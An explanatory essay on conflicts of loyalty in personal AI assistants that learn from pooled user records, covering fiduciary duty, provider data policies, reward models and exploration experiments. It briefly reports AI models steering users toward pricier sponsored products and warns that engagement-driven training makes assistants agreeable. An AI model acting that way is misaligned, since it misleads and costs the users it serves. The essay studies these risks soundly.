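# Divided Loyalty in Personal AI Agents That Learn from All Their Users

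## What does it mean for a personal AI agent to have divided loyalties?

A personal AI agent, or personal assistant, is an AI system that advises one person and acts on that person's behalf. It has divided loyalties when someone else's interests, as well as that person's, shape what it does. Lawyers, brokers and doctors have long faced the same problem. Personal AI agents differ in that one company may serve millions of people with a single system and improve that system using records of what it did for each of them.

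Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), names seven companies, including Amazon and Google, that have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, lists buying, switching services, negotiating and troubleshooting among the jobs people now give them.

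Ana, an invented user, has two such jobs for her assistant, which can read her email and write to companies for her. Her phone company has charged her $180 for a handset she returned, and her landlord wants to raise her rent from $1,500 to $1,650 a month when the lease ends. For the bill, the assistant finds the courier's receipt and opens a chat with the phone company. When the company refuses a refund, the assistant sends the tracking number and asks for a supervisor, and the company then refunds the charge. For the rent, Ana tells the assistant she would pay up to $1,620 before moving, because her son's school is nearby. The assistant keeps this from the landlord and proposes a two-year lease at $1,540, and the two sides settle on $1,560.

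Both jobs leave a record that includes Ana's instructions, the messages and replies, the step at which the phone company gave in, and the upper limit she never meant the landlord to know. The provider, the company that trains, runs and can change the assistant, holds that record. It can use the record to serve Ana better next year. It can also train the next version of the system on her record together with everyone else's, so that a stranger who has returned a phone gets a refund sooner. It is then no longer obvious that the assistant was working only for Ana in those two conversations.

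### The parties and what they want

Ana wants the refund and the lower rent, and she doesn't want the information she disclosed to go anywhere else. She also has some interest in an assistant that keeps improving, though she may never have thought about where the improvement comes from.

The provider wants revenue and a product that beats its rivals'. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, treats the developer as a full party to the relationship because it sets the assistant's behaviour and memory and can revise both after the user has come to rely on them. Sometimes one company trains the model and another offers it to the public, and "provider" here covers both. In such cases, Lange would assign the duties to whichever company controls the decision in question.

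Other users, who may include Ana's landlord, want their own assistants to learn what they can from Ana's record. Like Ana, they would also rather not have their own private disclosures shared. The records also mention people such as the phone company's clerk and Ana's son, who appear only because Ana dealt with them and who never accepted any terms of service. They can ask for little more than accuracy, some privacy and fair dealing.

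Lange draws on a model by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that has four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Pooling records requires dividing "society" further, because it would include both the stranger who gains from Ana's record and the child whose school the record mentions.

The assistant itself is not one of the interested parties. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, presume that software has no salary or pride to protect, and conclude that it could be more loyal than a human professional. If an assistant has divided loyalties, the cause is what people trained it to do and what they allow to happen to its records.

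### What loyalty asks for

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest. The core of that role is the duty of loyalty, which Lange defines as the duty to act in the other person's interests and not to subordinate them to one's own or a third party's. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from breaches this duty even if the venture does well, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. Under Lange's definition, a provider may still earn money from Ana, so long as its profit motive does not shape the assistant at her expense.

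*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws a stricter rule from the law of agency, under which all the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. Both versions rule out a secret kickback, but the difference between them matters for Ana's phone bill. She got her whole refund, so it is hard to say that anyone subordinated her interest. Yet the provider learned something of some commercial value, and under the stricter rule that is a benefit of the agent's work that went to someone other than Ana.

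Neither version generally binds providers today. Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, and proposes the duty as a standard for designers as well as regulators.

### Learning for Ana and learning from Ana

A provider that keeps Ana's record can learn from it in two ways. Private adaptation uses one user's records only to serve that user better. With saved memory, for example, the assistant can recall next spring that the landlord liked a two-year term. Pooled learning uses many users' records to change a system that serves all of them.

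Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built ShareMem, a memory system that stores users' preferences separately from procedures for doing tasks. This separation let them measure what each contributes. Each user's agent has its own store of that user's preferences, which no other agent can read. Procedures go into a common pool, and they describe how to do a certain kind of task and which preferences to look up along the way. Before a procedure enters the pool, a language model is assigned to replace personal details with blanks for the next user's agent to fill in.

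On tasks from real websites, agents with access to the shared pool of procedures got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more steps right than agents with only their own user's history, depending on the underlying model. In a separate test covering deliveries, in-store purchases and travel, the user's own preferences accounted for most of the improvement. With Qwen 3.6, they raised the success rate from about 7% to 27%, and the pool added roughly two more points. When agents could also use other users' preferences, average success was lower for all four models than when only procedures were shared.

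These gains are modest, and the website test favored pooling because it excluded any experience with the tested site from each user's own history. ShareMem also passes written notes between agents and leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the figures do not directly apply to training. Still, the gains go to the person the agent serves. Ana benefits from what strangers' assistants have learned, but sharing her own record mainly helps the strangers, because private adaptation can already use it to help her.

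### Three sources of division

An assistant can drift away from Ana's interests because of the provider's commercial interest, the interests of other users, or someone's pursuit of general knowledge. These causes tend to occur together, but they are worth separating because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

Advertising and commissions are the familiar example of divided loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books an expensive affiliated hotel and never mentions the cheaper, better-reviewed alternatives. According to OpenAI's announcement *Testing Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads in February to adults on the free and low-cost tiers of ChatGPT, the most widely known chatbot. It promised that ads would not influence answers, though past chats help decide which ad appears. By the end of August, OpenAI said the ads were bringing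 in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

OpenAI's promise depends on keeping the two systems apart. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to weigh a company's incentives against the user's welfare within the answer itself, and most of them favoured the company in many of the scenarios. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83% of the time. These test scenarios show that a company's incentives can steer a model's advice, but not how often any provider lets that happen.

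A provider's financial interests can also influence an assistant through training, even without advertisers. According to Lange, training on feedback about whether users benefited creates no conflict, but training on measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue does. A provider that trains on those engagement measures has its own reason to make the assistant agreeable when Ana needs it to challenge her.

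Aguirre and colleagues suggest that providers could remedy much of this by charging for access to the assistant, through a subscription or in the price of a phone, rather than earning money from what it does for users. Even if Ana's provider follows this advice and carries no ads, two sources of divided loyalty remain.

One source of divided loyalty is the agent's other users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) examines agents that take instructions from several people, and argues that such an agent needs an explicit rule for deciding between them when their aims conflict. Ana's assistant takes instructions only from Ana, but other users have already influenced it through training, where she cannot see them or argue with them. If most of the tenants it learned from preferred a quick settlement, it may lean towards one even when Ana would have held out. If her landlord uses the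 same assistant, what it learned from tenants' negotiations may also help him bargain. Lange's account deals with one user and one developer at a time and leaves conflicts between users for later work, so it does not settle either case.

A provider can have reason to pursue general knowledge through its assistant even when no sponsor or rival is involved. Suppose its researchers want to know whether tenants do better by opening with a low figure or by offering a longer lease. They could have the assistant try each approach on thousands of tenants and compare the rents. Ana's assistant would then offer the longer lease because she was randomly assigned to that group. A charity that ran the assistant at a loss would have the same reason to run this experiment.

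Pooled learning can involve all three sources, but unlike with advertising, the user may also benefit. When a commission steers Ana to a more expensive hotel, she ultimately pays for the provider's gain. With pooled learning, she may gain too. Aguirre and colleagues give the example of spam filters, which work because they share what many people have marked as spam. They expect loyal assistants to make more sharing of this kind possible, since people would trust them with more information.

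Genasci Smith and colleagues instead list model training with advertising and third-party sales as a use of agent data that should require informed consent. They compare it to a lawyer using one client's information to benefit another, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client is not harmed. In both the spam filter and the lawyer examples, one person's information helps someone else. Ana's phone bill resembles the spam filter example, while her rent ceiling looks more like the client's secret. Lange's remark about feedback does not settle which comparison applies. Training on what benefits users may be just what loyalty requires, but users can benefit on average while one of them loses.

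### The doctor who also studies the patient

People in medicine have argued for decades about a similar position, that of a doctor who treats a patient while also enrolling them in a study. According to Resnik (2009), in *The clinical investigator-subject relationship*, the doctor owes the patient the best available care and undivided loyalty as a clinician, but as a scientist has to follow the study's protocol, which may assign treatments at random. For instance, a woman with breast cancer may prefer the less disfiguring of two operations, and the protocol may give her the other.

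Much of this debate depends on a distinction between research and practice, which Resnik takes from the *Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission. Research aims to produce knowledge that applies beyond the individual case, while practice aims to benefit the person served. By this test, fighting Ana's phone bill is practice and comparing two ways to open a rent negotiation looks like research, although Ana may not be able to tell them apart.

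Doctors and ethicists disagree about how deep the conflict goes. Under the 2024 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), the purposes of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". Some critics whom Resnik discusses reply that an investigator does not owe a research subject optimal care, provided that the subject understands this and agrees. Trachtman (2019), in *Research imperative*, goes further and proposes that inviting one's own patient into an approved trial may be the best care on offer. Some doctors who hold both roles report little strain. One interviewed for *Accountability and pediatric physician-researchers* explained that "if something has to give, it is the protocol". Erickson points out that a doctor who recommends a drug trial should also disclose any financial stake in the drug,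 which would be a separate conflict on top of the scientific one.

More recently, some health systems have tried to combine the two activities. A learning health system routinely learns from the care it gives and uses what it learns in later care. The National Academy of Medicine's *Learning Health System* describes new knowledge as "an integral by-product of the delivery experience", and suggests that each visit to a doctor could improve both the system and the patient's own health. A provider of personal assistants could offer Ana nearly the same thing.

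The comparison is inexact because a doctor holds both roles and can decide at the bedside that the study must wait. Training happens separately from the assistant's work for Ana, perhaps months later, and the people who run it will never hear about her rent. This separation may make the conflict milder, since later training can't affect a refund she has already received. It may also make the conflict harder to manage, because nobody in the training process has the job of putting Ana first.

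### Where the disagreement lies

Ana's two jobs let us ask whether the conflict is present in all pooled learning or only in some forms of it, which is a more precise question than whether her assistant is loyal.

Someone who answers "all" would say that the assistant's loyalty is divided once the provider uses Ana's record to benefit other people. Under the stricter version of loyalty, that use is enough, even if the lesson is as harmless as sending the tracking number first. Someone who answers "some" would also require that the provider changed what the assistant did for Ana in order to learn from it, that the lesson could later hurt her, or that training on everyone left her with an assistant less suited to her. On that view, the assistant's loyalty might be undivided in the phone bill case but divided in the rent negotiation, even with the same provider and privacy settings.

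## How do assistants learn from the people they serve?

Ana has her refund and her new lease, and the provider has a record of both conversations. Before those conversations can change how the assistant treats anyone else, the provider usually stores them, filters them, removes identifying details, has people read a sample, picks a training set, trains a new model and releases it to all users. Companies differ in the order of these steps and in how much they disclose. Ana can keep her record out entirely at the start of this process, but she can refuse almost nothing by the end.

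### From Ana's conversation to everyone's model

Ana's record includes what she typed, such as the $1,620 she would pay before moving, and the assistant's replies. It may also include what the assistant read for her. If a user allows training, Anthropic may use the entire conversation to train its assistant, Claude, along with data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside a web browser. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat. If Claude found the courier's receipt through such a connection, the original email would be excluded, but a tracking number that Ana pasted into the chat could be included.

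OpenAI's rule is harder to apply. Its training setting covers "eligible conversation content", and OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that some connected sources have restrictions that can exclude their content from training, so Ana would have to look up each source separately. The question matters more as people hand over more work. OpenAI now offers always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Such an agent can build up a much fuller record than a chat does.

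Opting out of training works best before a conversation starts. Ana can turn off the training setting, or she can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic don't use these chats to improve their models, though OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The provider then filters out conversations it has promised not to use, such as those of people who refused. It may also remove spam and duplicates, as OpenAI (2025) describes doing with text from the web. Some conversations get through despite a refusal. If Ana opts out and later taps thumbs-up because she is pleased with her refund, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it too. Whatever the user's setting, it may also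 train its safety models on conversations that its safety systems flag. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a special-access programme for sensitive work, and uses content from those sessions to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

Both companies then separate the conversation from the user's account. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" (*How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*). OpenAI has built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and email addresses and is meant to distinguish an official business address from a private person's contact details. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible".

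Such a tool could remove Ana's name and her landlord's address but leave in that the tenant pays $1,500 in rent, faces an increase to $1,650 and would accept $1,620 because of a child's school. Those figures don't identify anyone on their own, and they are what makes the conversation useful for learning to negotiate, so a provider has little reason to remove them.

This is also the first point at which deletion can fail. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Separating Ana's chat from her account protects her from a curious reader, but it also removes the obvious way to find the chat when she asks to have it deleted.

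OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out prevents access only for the last purpose. The company also sends selected portions of user content to outside firms for annotation, in which a person labels a conversation, for instance by marking which reply was better.

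The provider selects a training set from the filtered and labelled records. Opting out this late can still have an effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI make different promises about it. If Ana turns the setting off in June, Anthropic will stop using her stored chats from March in future training runs. Her data will stay in runs that have already started and models that have already been trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. OpenAI promises that "new conversations" will not go into training once a user opts out. That wording does not cover Ana's chats from March, so she would do better to delete them as well, and to do so early.

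Training then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. Each example changes many weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again, so no part of the finished model comes from Ana's data alone. Anthropic says that a model does not store text "like a database". This is somewhat reassuring for privacy, but it also explains why a deletion request comes too late at this stage. The dependable way to remove her contribution would be to retrain the model without it.

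Finally, the provider releases the new model to all its customers, including Ana's landlord if he is one, and people who refused to share their records. If Ana refused, her own negotiation would stay out of the training set, but her assistant would still pick up whatever habits the model had learned from other tenants.

### The routes by which a provider learns

"Training on conversations" covers several techniques, which draw on different parts of the record. In fine-tuning, the provider trains an existing model further on chosen examples, so that replies like the recorded ones become more likely in similar situations. Suppose the provider chooses the conversation about Ana's phone bill because it ended in a refund. That one example would change very little, but after thousands like it, the model might tend to send proof of return before arguing. OpenAI confirms that it improves ChatGPT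 by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out.

Ratings contain less information than a whole conversation, but they are quick to give and easy to count. A provider can use them to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. In a simple version, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and converts it to a predicted chance of a thumbs-up using the formula 1/(1 + e^−r). A score of 0 means an even chance, and a score of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit people's ratings. Many developers use comparisons between answers instead, in which case the predicted chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores.

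The provider then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. A high score means people would probably approve of an answer, even if it doesn't help them. In a 2025 description of its training process, OpenAI says it uses feedback from paid trainers, employees, people who test the model for harms, and users whose settings allow it.

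Reinforcement learning from live use replaces the rating with a measure of what people do next. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, published an example in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. If the company wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%, it can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. The expected reward for a suggestion is then 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25 and is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor released new versions of the model throughout the day and trained on users' reactions to them. It reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

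Coding suits this method because the user's reaction arrives within seconds. A rent negotiation takes weeks, and the provider has to decide what counts as success. It could score the result by how far the rent ended below the tenant's limit, a gap of $60 in Ana's case. Her limit, the figure she most wanted to keep private, would then be part of the training signal, even if no later user could extract it from the model.

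A provider can also learn without training on anyone's words, through randomised product tests like the comparison of two ways to open a rent negotiation. If one version gets better results, the provider can adopt it for everybody, but some people get the worse version during the test. A setting that covers only training on conversations would not keep Ana out of the test.

Aggregate statistics are further removed from the individual. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Figures like these can guide what a company builds next while revealing very little about any one user. In its privacy policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to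 use aggregated or de-identified data to analyse usage, add features and conduct research, and promises not to re-identify people unless the law requires it. These two kinds of data should be treated separately, because a de-identified copy of Ana's conversation might still contain her ceiling, which a count of rent disputes would not.

Agents can pass lessons between users through shared memory, without any training. Hu and colleagues' ShareMem system, for example, transfers written procedures from one user's agent to another's. Because each procedure is a separate note, an operator could in principle find and delete it, which is much harder with a lesson spread across a model's weights.

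### Memory kept for one user

Private adaptation uses some of the same records but usually leaves the shared model alone. Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain the main methods in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Within one conversation, the software can add earlier messages to each new request so the model can use them. Across conversations, it can store a summary or a few facts and supply them when relevant. Sampson and Bogen compare this to a filing cabinet. A retrieved note about Ana's landlord would go to the same model that everyone else uses.

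Other methods are harder for a user to inspect. In user modelling, a separate AI model summarises someone's behaviour in a profile, sometimes a long string of numbers, which the assistant takes into account. Sampson and Bogen warn that it can be hard to tell which traits such a profile has captured. A provider could also fine-tune a model on one person's messages, perhaps running the training on that person's phone, though companies more commonly fine-tune for a whole group of customers or a specialised field.

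Keeping a memory for Ana does not stop the provider from using the original conversation elsewhere. Sampson and Bogen note that a company may store the logs for further training even when they play no part in personalisation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for memory and training. Ana can therefore turn training off and leave memory on, and her assistant will still remember her landlord's preferences. If she instead turned off only memory, the assistant would forget her while the provider went on learning from her.

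That combination shows that a provider can offer much of the personal benefit without pooling the record. Ana would still have to find both settings and remember that disconnecting her email does not erase what ChatGPT has already saved from it in chats or memories.

### Settings at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

By September 2026, most major chatbots trained on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products, using rules that both companies still had online in the second half of 2026, although Anthropic's retention notice dates from August 2025 and its article on which data it may train on dates from March 2026.

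| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | Training on for Free, Plus and Pro | New users choose at sign-up; the policy permits training unless the setting is off |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat; voice has a separate control | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models", or use an incognito chat |
| Retention | Saved chats stay in the history; after the user deletes one, removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days; rated chats up to five years |
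| Review | Staff and contractors may read chats for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Safety review of flagged chats, whatever the training setting |
| Business accounts | No training by default; organisations can opt in | No training unless the customer joins a partner programme, opts in or sends feedback |
| Connected apps and agent actions | "Eligible" content only; some connected sources excluded; separate setting for the working environments of Codex, its coding agent | Claude for Chrome data included; raw content from connected services excluded unless copied into the chat |

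Anthropic and outside observers describe the company's default differently. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the change as "giving users the choice" to contribute. Existing users had until October 8 of that year to choose, and after that they could not keep using Claude without choosing. The summary attached to the notice, which Anthropic edited in October 2026, describes users as able to opt in.

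Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read the same change as a move in the opposite direction, because the revised privacy policy allows training unless the user disables the setting. Wheeler works with Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Both descriptions have some basis. Anthropic does ask people, but someone who never touches the setting no longer has the protection they had before. This leaves open whether a choice presented this way amounts to consent.

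Paying for an assistant does not change the default training setting, so the subscriptions that Aguirre and colleagues favour can improve loyalty only to a limited extent. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro start with the same training setting as people on the free plan, and Anthropic's consumer rules treat its free and paid plans alike. A subscription may reduce the influence of advertising, but the provider still has a use for users' records.

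### What the Stanford policy study found

The most systematic comparison of providers' rules is a little older. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market by some estimates. The Stanford team collected the policies in force in May 2025, followed links to related documents, and opened new accounts to see what each company showed its users. They coded the documents by hand, mostly using the categories in California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They also took account of Anthropic's later change.

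The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. There, they relied on a notice in the chatbot that the company might review and retain users' interactions to improve its AI models.

For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the study recorded the following rules as of May 2025.

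| | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Way to refuse | Recorded as available, but hard to find | No clear route | Yes |
| Retention | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 at the user's choice; chats that people had reviewed, three years | As long as Meta needs the data | Not indefinite for ordinary chats |
| Human review for training | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
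| Training on data from the company's other products | Yes | Yes, including posts and photos but not private messages | Yes, including Bing, MSN and interactions with ads |

The study's summary table lists an opt-out for Google, but its text describes the route as unclear, and the entry on refusing at Google reflects this inconsistency. The study did not cover xAI, but *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes the company's assistant, Grok, among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses.

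The retention figures can also understate how long companies keep or benefit from chats. King and colleagues found that every company appeared to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, even where ordinary chats had an expiry date. A company that deletes a chat on schedule may still benefit from it through a model already trained on it.

Only Microsoft said it removed specific personal details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from users' chats before training on them. Others may have done the same without disclosing it in these documents. The researchers doubted that removal would be enough, since people reveal themselves through context and language models can infer what they leave out. They cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifiable information,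 and the journalists identified at least one person from the material they received.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so for teenagers who opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed accounts from the age of 13 and did not say they treated children's chats differently, from which the researchers inferred that they trained on them too. This inference is weaker evidence than Google's explicit policy.

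King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to piece together its rules, and in nearly every case they found practices described on a secondary page but not in the company's main privacy policy. A study of policies can show what companies allow themselves to do, but not how many conversations they select or how well their filters work. Those facts would matter more to Ana than the wording of a setting, and she has no practical way to check them.

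The companies typically excluded business customers' data from training. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which organisations get a protection by default that consumers have to ask for, if they can get it at all. If Ana's employer had supplied her assistant under such a contract, her rent ceiling would have stayed out of training unless the employer agreed to share it.

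## What does a user lose when the assistant tries something new on them?

Ana's assistant got her $180 back by sending the tracking number and then asking for a supervisor. Suppose the provider suspects that another approach, such as opening with a formal notice of complaint, would win more refunds. If no assistant has ever tried it, the provider can't find out from old records. An assistant has to try it on some user's bill first, and that user may get an approach that looks slightly worse than the usual one. The user bears any loss while the assistant is working for them, so removing names from the record afterwards doesn't reduce it.

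### Exploration and regret

Exploration means trying an option that looks no better than the alternatives, or even worse, to learn how good it is. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on current evidence. Economists and computer scientists study the choice between them through the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler facing several similar-looking slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

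*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes the basic version of this problem. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one machine, or "arm", and collects a reward. The algorithm does not know any arm's average reward, and each round shows it only the reward from the arm it picked. For the provider, each disputed bill is a round, each way of arguing is an arm, and a refund counts as a reward of 1.

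Regret measures the cost of not knowing the best arm from the start. If that arm pays μ* on average, then

regret = T × μ* − expected total reward over the T rounds.

This is a total over all rounds, so it makes no difference to regret which users go without a refund.

An algorithm that only exploits is called greedy. If the old approach wins 60% of disputes and the new one seems likely to win 58%, a greedy algorithm will never try the new one, and its estimate will stay at 58% even if the true figure is 66%. Better algorithms also explore. Slivkins shows that with two approaches to choose from, a fixed schedule of exploration can keep worst-case regret to roughly T^(2/3), and an algorithm that adjusts to results can keep it to roughly √T. For a million users, that means about 10,000 lost refunds with the fixed schedule and about 1,000 with the adaptive algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithmic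 factors.

### A test on a thousand bills

Suppose the provider knows from long experience that the old approach wins 60% of disputes. The new approach is equally likely to win 50% or 66%, so its expected win rate is 58%. The provider tries it on 1,000 users and then uses the better approach for the next million.

| | If the new approach wins 50% | If it wins 66% | In expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
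| 1,000 tested users | 100 fewer refunds | 60 more | 20 fewer |
| Next million users | No change | 60,000 more | 30,000 more |

The test loses 20 expected refunds and gains 30,000. A smaller test, on only 100 users, would lose just 2 expected refunds but carry about a one-in-twenty risk of choosing the wrong approach. With a million users to follow, that risk would mean losing about 4,000 refunds in expectation. A provider with more users therefore has reason to test on more of them.

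Being tested once lowers a user's chance of a refund by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of $3.60 on a $180 bill. Because there is a 50% chance of a 6-point improvement, her chance of success in every later dispute rises by an expected 3 points. After one later dispute, she can expect to be better off than if the provider had tested nobody.

But she would gain the same 3 points if the provider had tested only other people, because her one result adds almost nothing to the other 999. She would therefore be best off if the test left her out. Whether she has a duty to take her turn rather than free-ride is a separate question.

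Everyone can favour the policy before anyone knows who will be tested. If the provider picks its 1,000 users at random from a million, Ana has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.002 points, against an expected gain of 3 points in her next dispute. But if the provider picks her, the assistant will send the phone company a message with an estimated 58% chance of success when it could have sent one with a 60% chance. Although the policy is good for Ana, the assistant is not doing its best for her when it sends that message. Someone who judges loyalty over the whole relationship could accept this, but someone who judges it task by task could not, however small the loss.

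Even in the long run, Ana can benefit from the experiment only if she keeps using the assistant for similar tasks. If she cancels her subscription next month, or never has another bill to dispute, she bears the loss and gains nothing from what the assistant learned.

Providers can reduce users' total losses by adjusting how often they use each approach as results come in. A fixed test keeps giving people the new approach even when early results are poor. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this. Before each dispute, the algorithm randomly draws one possible set of success rates, with more plausible sets more likely to be drawn, and uses the approach with the highest rate in that set. At first, half the draws would put the new approach's success rate at 66%, so about half of users would get it. If it won 14 of its first 20 disputes, the probability that it is the better approach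 would rise to about 83%, and so would its share of users. If it won only 10 of the 20, both figures would fall to about 25%.

Fewer people then get the worse approach, but each of them loses more. After 10 successes in 20 tries, the new approach has an expected success rate of 54%, so each user who still gets it loses 6 percentage points instead of 2.

### Personal care and equipoise

Doctors who randomise patients face the same gap between a good policy and a good decision for one person. In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the legal scholar Charles Fried gave a demanding account of what these doctors owe their patients. According to Dove's *Book review* (2017), Fried gives patients a right to personal care with four features. The patient knows the relevant facts about her situation (lucidity), is free from fraud and force (autonomy), can rely on the doctor's loyalty (fidelity), and has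 her particular circumstances taken seriously (humanity).

Fried argued that every participant in a randomised trial is at a disadvantage, because the doctor does not choose their care "exclusively out of a concern for their individual well-being". Defenders of these trials often call them fair because everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but Fried thought equal chances did not address this disadvantage.

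This changes who counts as losing something in the bill test. If the provider randomises between the two approaches, a user who gets the old one loses no expected success. By Fried's reasoning she still loses something, because the provider assigned her approach at random without considering which one suited her case. Fried thought trials were acceptable if patients agreed to them with full disclosure, and that this was worth requiring even if it slowed medical progress.

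Researchers adopted equipoise, genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better, as the rule for when a doctor could offer a trial in good conscience. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that people had misunderstood the idea. If equipoise means exactly balanced evidence, which Freedman called theoretical equipoise, the first few results of a trial can destroy it. The bill test would fail this standard immediately, since 58 is less than 60.

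Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A trial is ethical if it begins in that state and has a reasonable prospect of settling the disagreement. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still take part if she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman reasoned that good medicine rests on professional consensus, so one doctor's hunch carries no special authority. The experts need not split evenly. *Rejoinder*, part of a debate about adaptive trials, argues that if 40% of experts could ethically give a treatment to their own patients, randomising some patients to it can't be unethical.

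Freedman also considered an argument much like the bill calculation. Meier had suggested that most people would give up a modest expected gain so that everyone could learn something useful. Freedman called this a counsel of desperation and doubted that enough very ill patients would be so generous. Much less is at stake with a phone bill, so that doubt is weaker here. But Freedman also objected that a competent doctor should not offer a treatment she judges inferior, even to a patient who would accept it, and that objection still applies.

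Miller and Brody (2007) argue in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* that clinical equipoise conflates two principles. The first is that a trial should address a question whose answer nobody yet knows. The second is that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo can satisfy the first and violate the second, because effective antidepressants already exist.

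Miller and Brody's main complaint is that if a doctor fulfils her duty whenever the patient ends up with a treatment some experts favour, she might as well toss a coin, which reduces her to a "medication-dispensing machine". In ordinary care, a doctor has to judge what is best for this particular patient. They conclude that research is a different activity and should follow different rules. Researchers may ask people to accept some uncompensated risk for the sake of others if the question is valuable, the design is sound, the risk is not excessive, and they obtain consent and do not exploit anyone.

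Defenders of Freedman have a reply in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, which treats clinical equipoise as the test for whether an ethics committee may approve a trial and adds a separate "clinical judgment principle" to protect each patient. This answers part of the objection, but it also concedes that disagreement among experts does not release a doctor from her duty to her own patient. Despite the criticism, clinicians and researchers still broadly accept equipoise, according to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*.

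### When the assistant has its own estimate

If experts on consumer disputes honestly disagree about which of the two ways of contesting a bill works better, clinical equipoise would permit the provider's test. But the assistant may have an estimate of what would work best for Ana, and it is less clear that disagreement among outside experts entitles the provider to set that estimate aside.

Arguably, it does. *In the Literature* (2004) points out that a doctor who must form a view independent of her profession's will be relying on the same kind of private judgment that made personal equipoise unreliable. A model's estimate can be wrong too. The provider's figure of 58% comes from a guess that the new approach is equally likely to win 50% or 66%, so the 2-point gap is weak evidence about anyone's bill.

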